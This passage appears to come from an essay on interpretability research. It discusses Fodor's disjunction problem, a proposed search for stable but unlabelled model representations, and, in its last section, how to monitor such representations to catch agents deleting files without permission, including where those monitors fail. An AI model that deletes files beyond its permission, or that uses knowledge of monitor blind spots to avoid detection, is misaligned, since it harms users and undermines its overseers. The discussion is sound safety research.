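Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in the 1980s. Suppose an internal state is active when a system detects a dog, and sometimes when it detects a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a dog or a badly lit horse" and always be right. Even if the state were active in exactly the same cases in two models, that wouldn't settle which is true. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with the state. For instance,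 if the system prepares to throw a stick, that favours "dog". This is a good reason to study how models use their representations as well as how similar they are.

### Searching without a concept in mind

Nobody can specify a xeno-representation in advance, so Pierucci and colleagues propose to put off asking what one means until later. A candidate would have three characteristics.

1. It recurs reliably across a defined set of inputs.
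2. Steering or ablating it changes something measurable, such as which tool an agent chooses.
3. Attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

The second test needs controls, because any large change to a model's activations may disrupt its behavior. If steering a candidate changes the choice of tool in 30 of 100 runs, but steering a random direction with the same strength changes it in 28, the result is probably not evidence that the candidate matters. The paper also recommends finding candidates on one set of data and testing them on another. If 10,000 useless candidates each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 500 would pass the first test, but only about 25 of those would pass a second, independent one.

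Researchers would also study a candidate's geometry, including how many dimensions it occupies, what lies near it and whether it persists across layers. The geometry can help reveal what the candidate means. For example, a researcher who found the curve in Claude's character counter might notice that moving along it brought a line break closer, and work out that it measured position in the line.

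The third characteristic is the weakest, because the tool may be causing the inconsistent labels. Many neurons in language models would once have had it, although most of them have an ordinary meaning if Cammarata is right. The search can therefore find representations that nobody has explained, but it can't show that they are impossible to explain. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

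They have published a plan for this search but no results from a real model. The search would be worth running even if X is empty, because it would produce a list of stable and influential structures that nobody can explain, and auditors could examine those first.

### Monitoring a representation that nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues argue that control may sometimes have to come before understanding. In principle, developers can monitor a representation without knowing what it means. If a certain direction is usually active shortly before an agent deletes files without permission, they can pause the agent whenever that direction is active. Random image transformations can already block an attack without anyone knowing what pattern it exploited.

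But someone first has to connect the representation to a harm that people recognise. The monitor could then give early warning of unauthorised deletions, but it wouldn't help with a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure.

False alarms would also be harder to deal with. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. The monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If reviewers knew that the signal meant "about to delete something", they could check whether the user had asked for a deletion and quickly dismiss many of the alarms. With an unnamed signal, they would have to assess each action without knowing what had set off the alarm.

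Knowing what a representation means also helps people predict where a monitor will fail. Developers who know that a probe detects deceit can test it on fiction and poker, where deceit is harmless. For an unnamed representation, they would have to test a wide range of inputs and hope to include the ones on which the monitor fails.

The same difficulty would arise whenever developers retrained the model, because the representation might move to a different direction. They could find the refusal direction again by collecting new examples of refusals. For an unnamed representation, they could only reuse the inputs that had activated the old direction, and they would have trouble telling whether the new direction represented the same thing.
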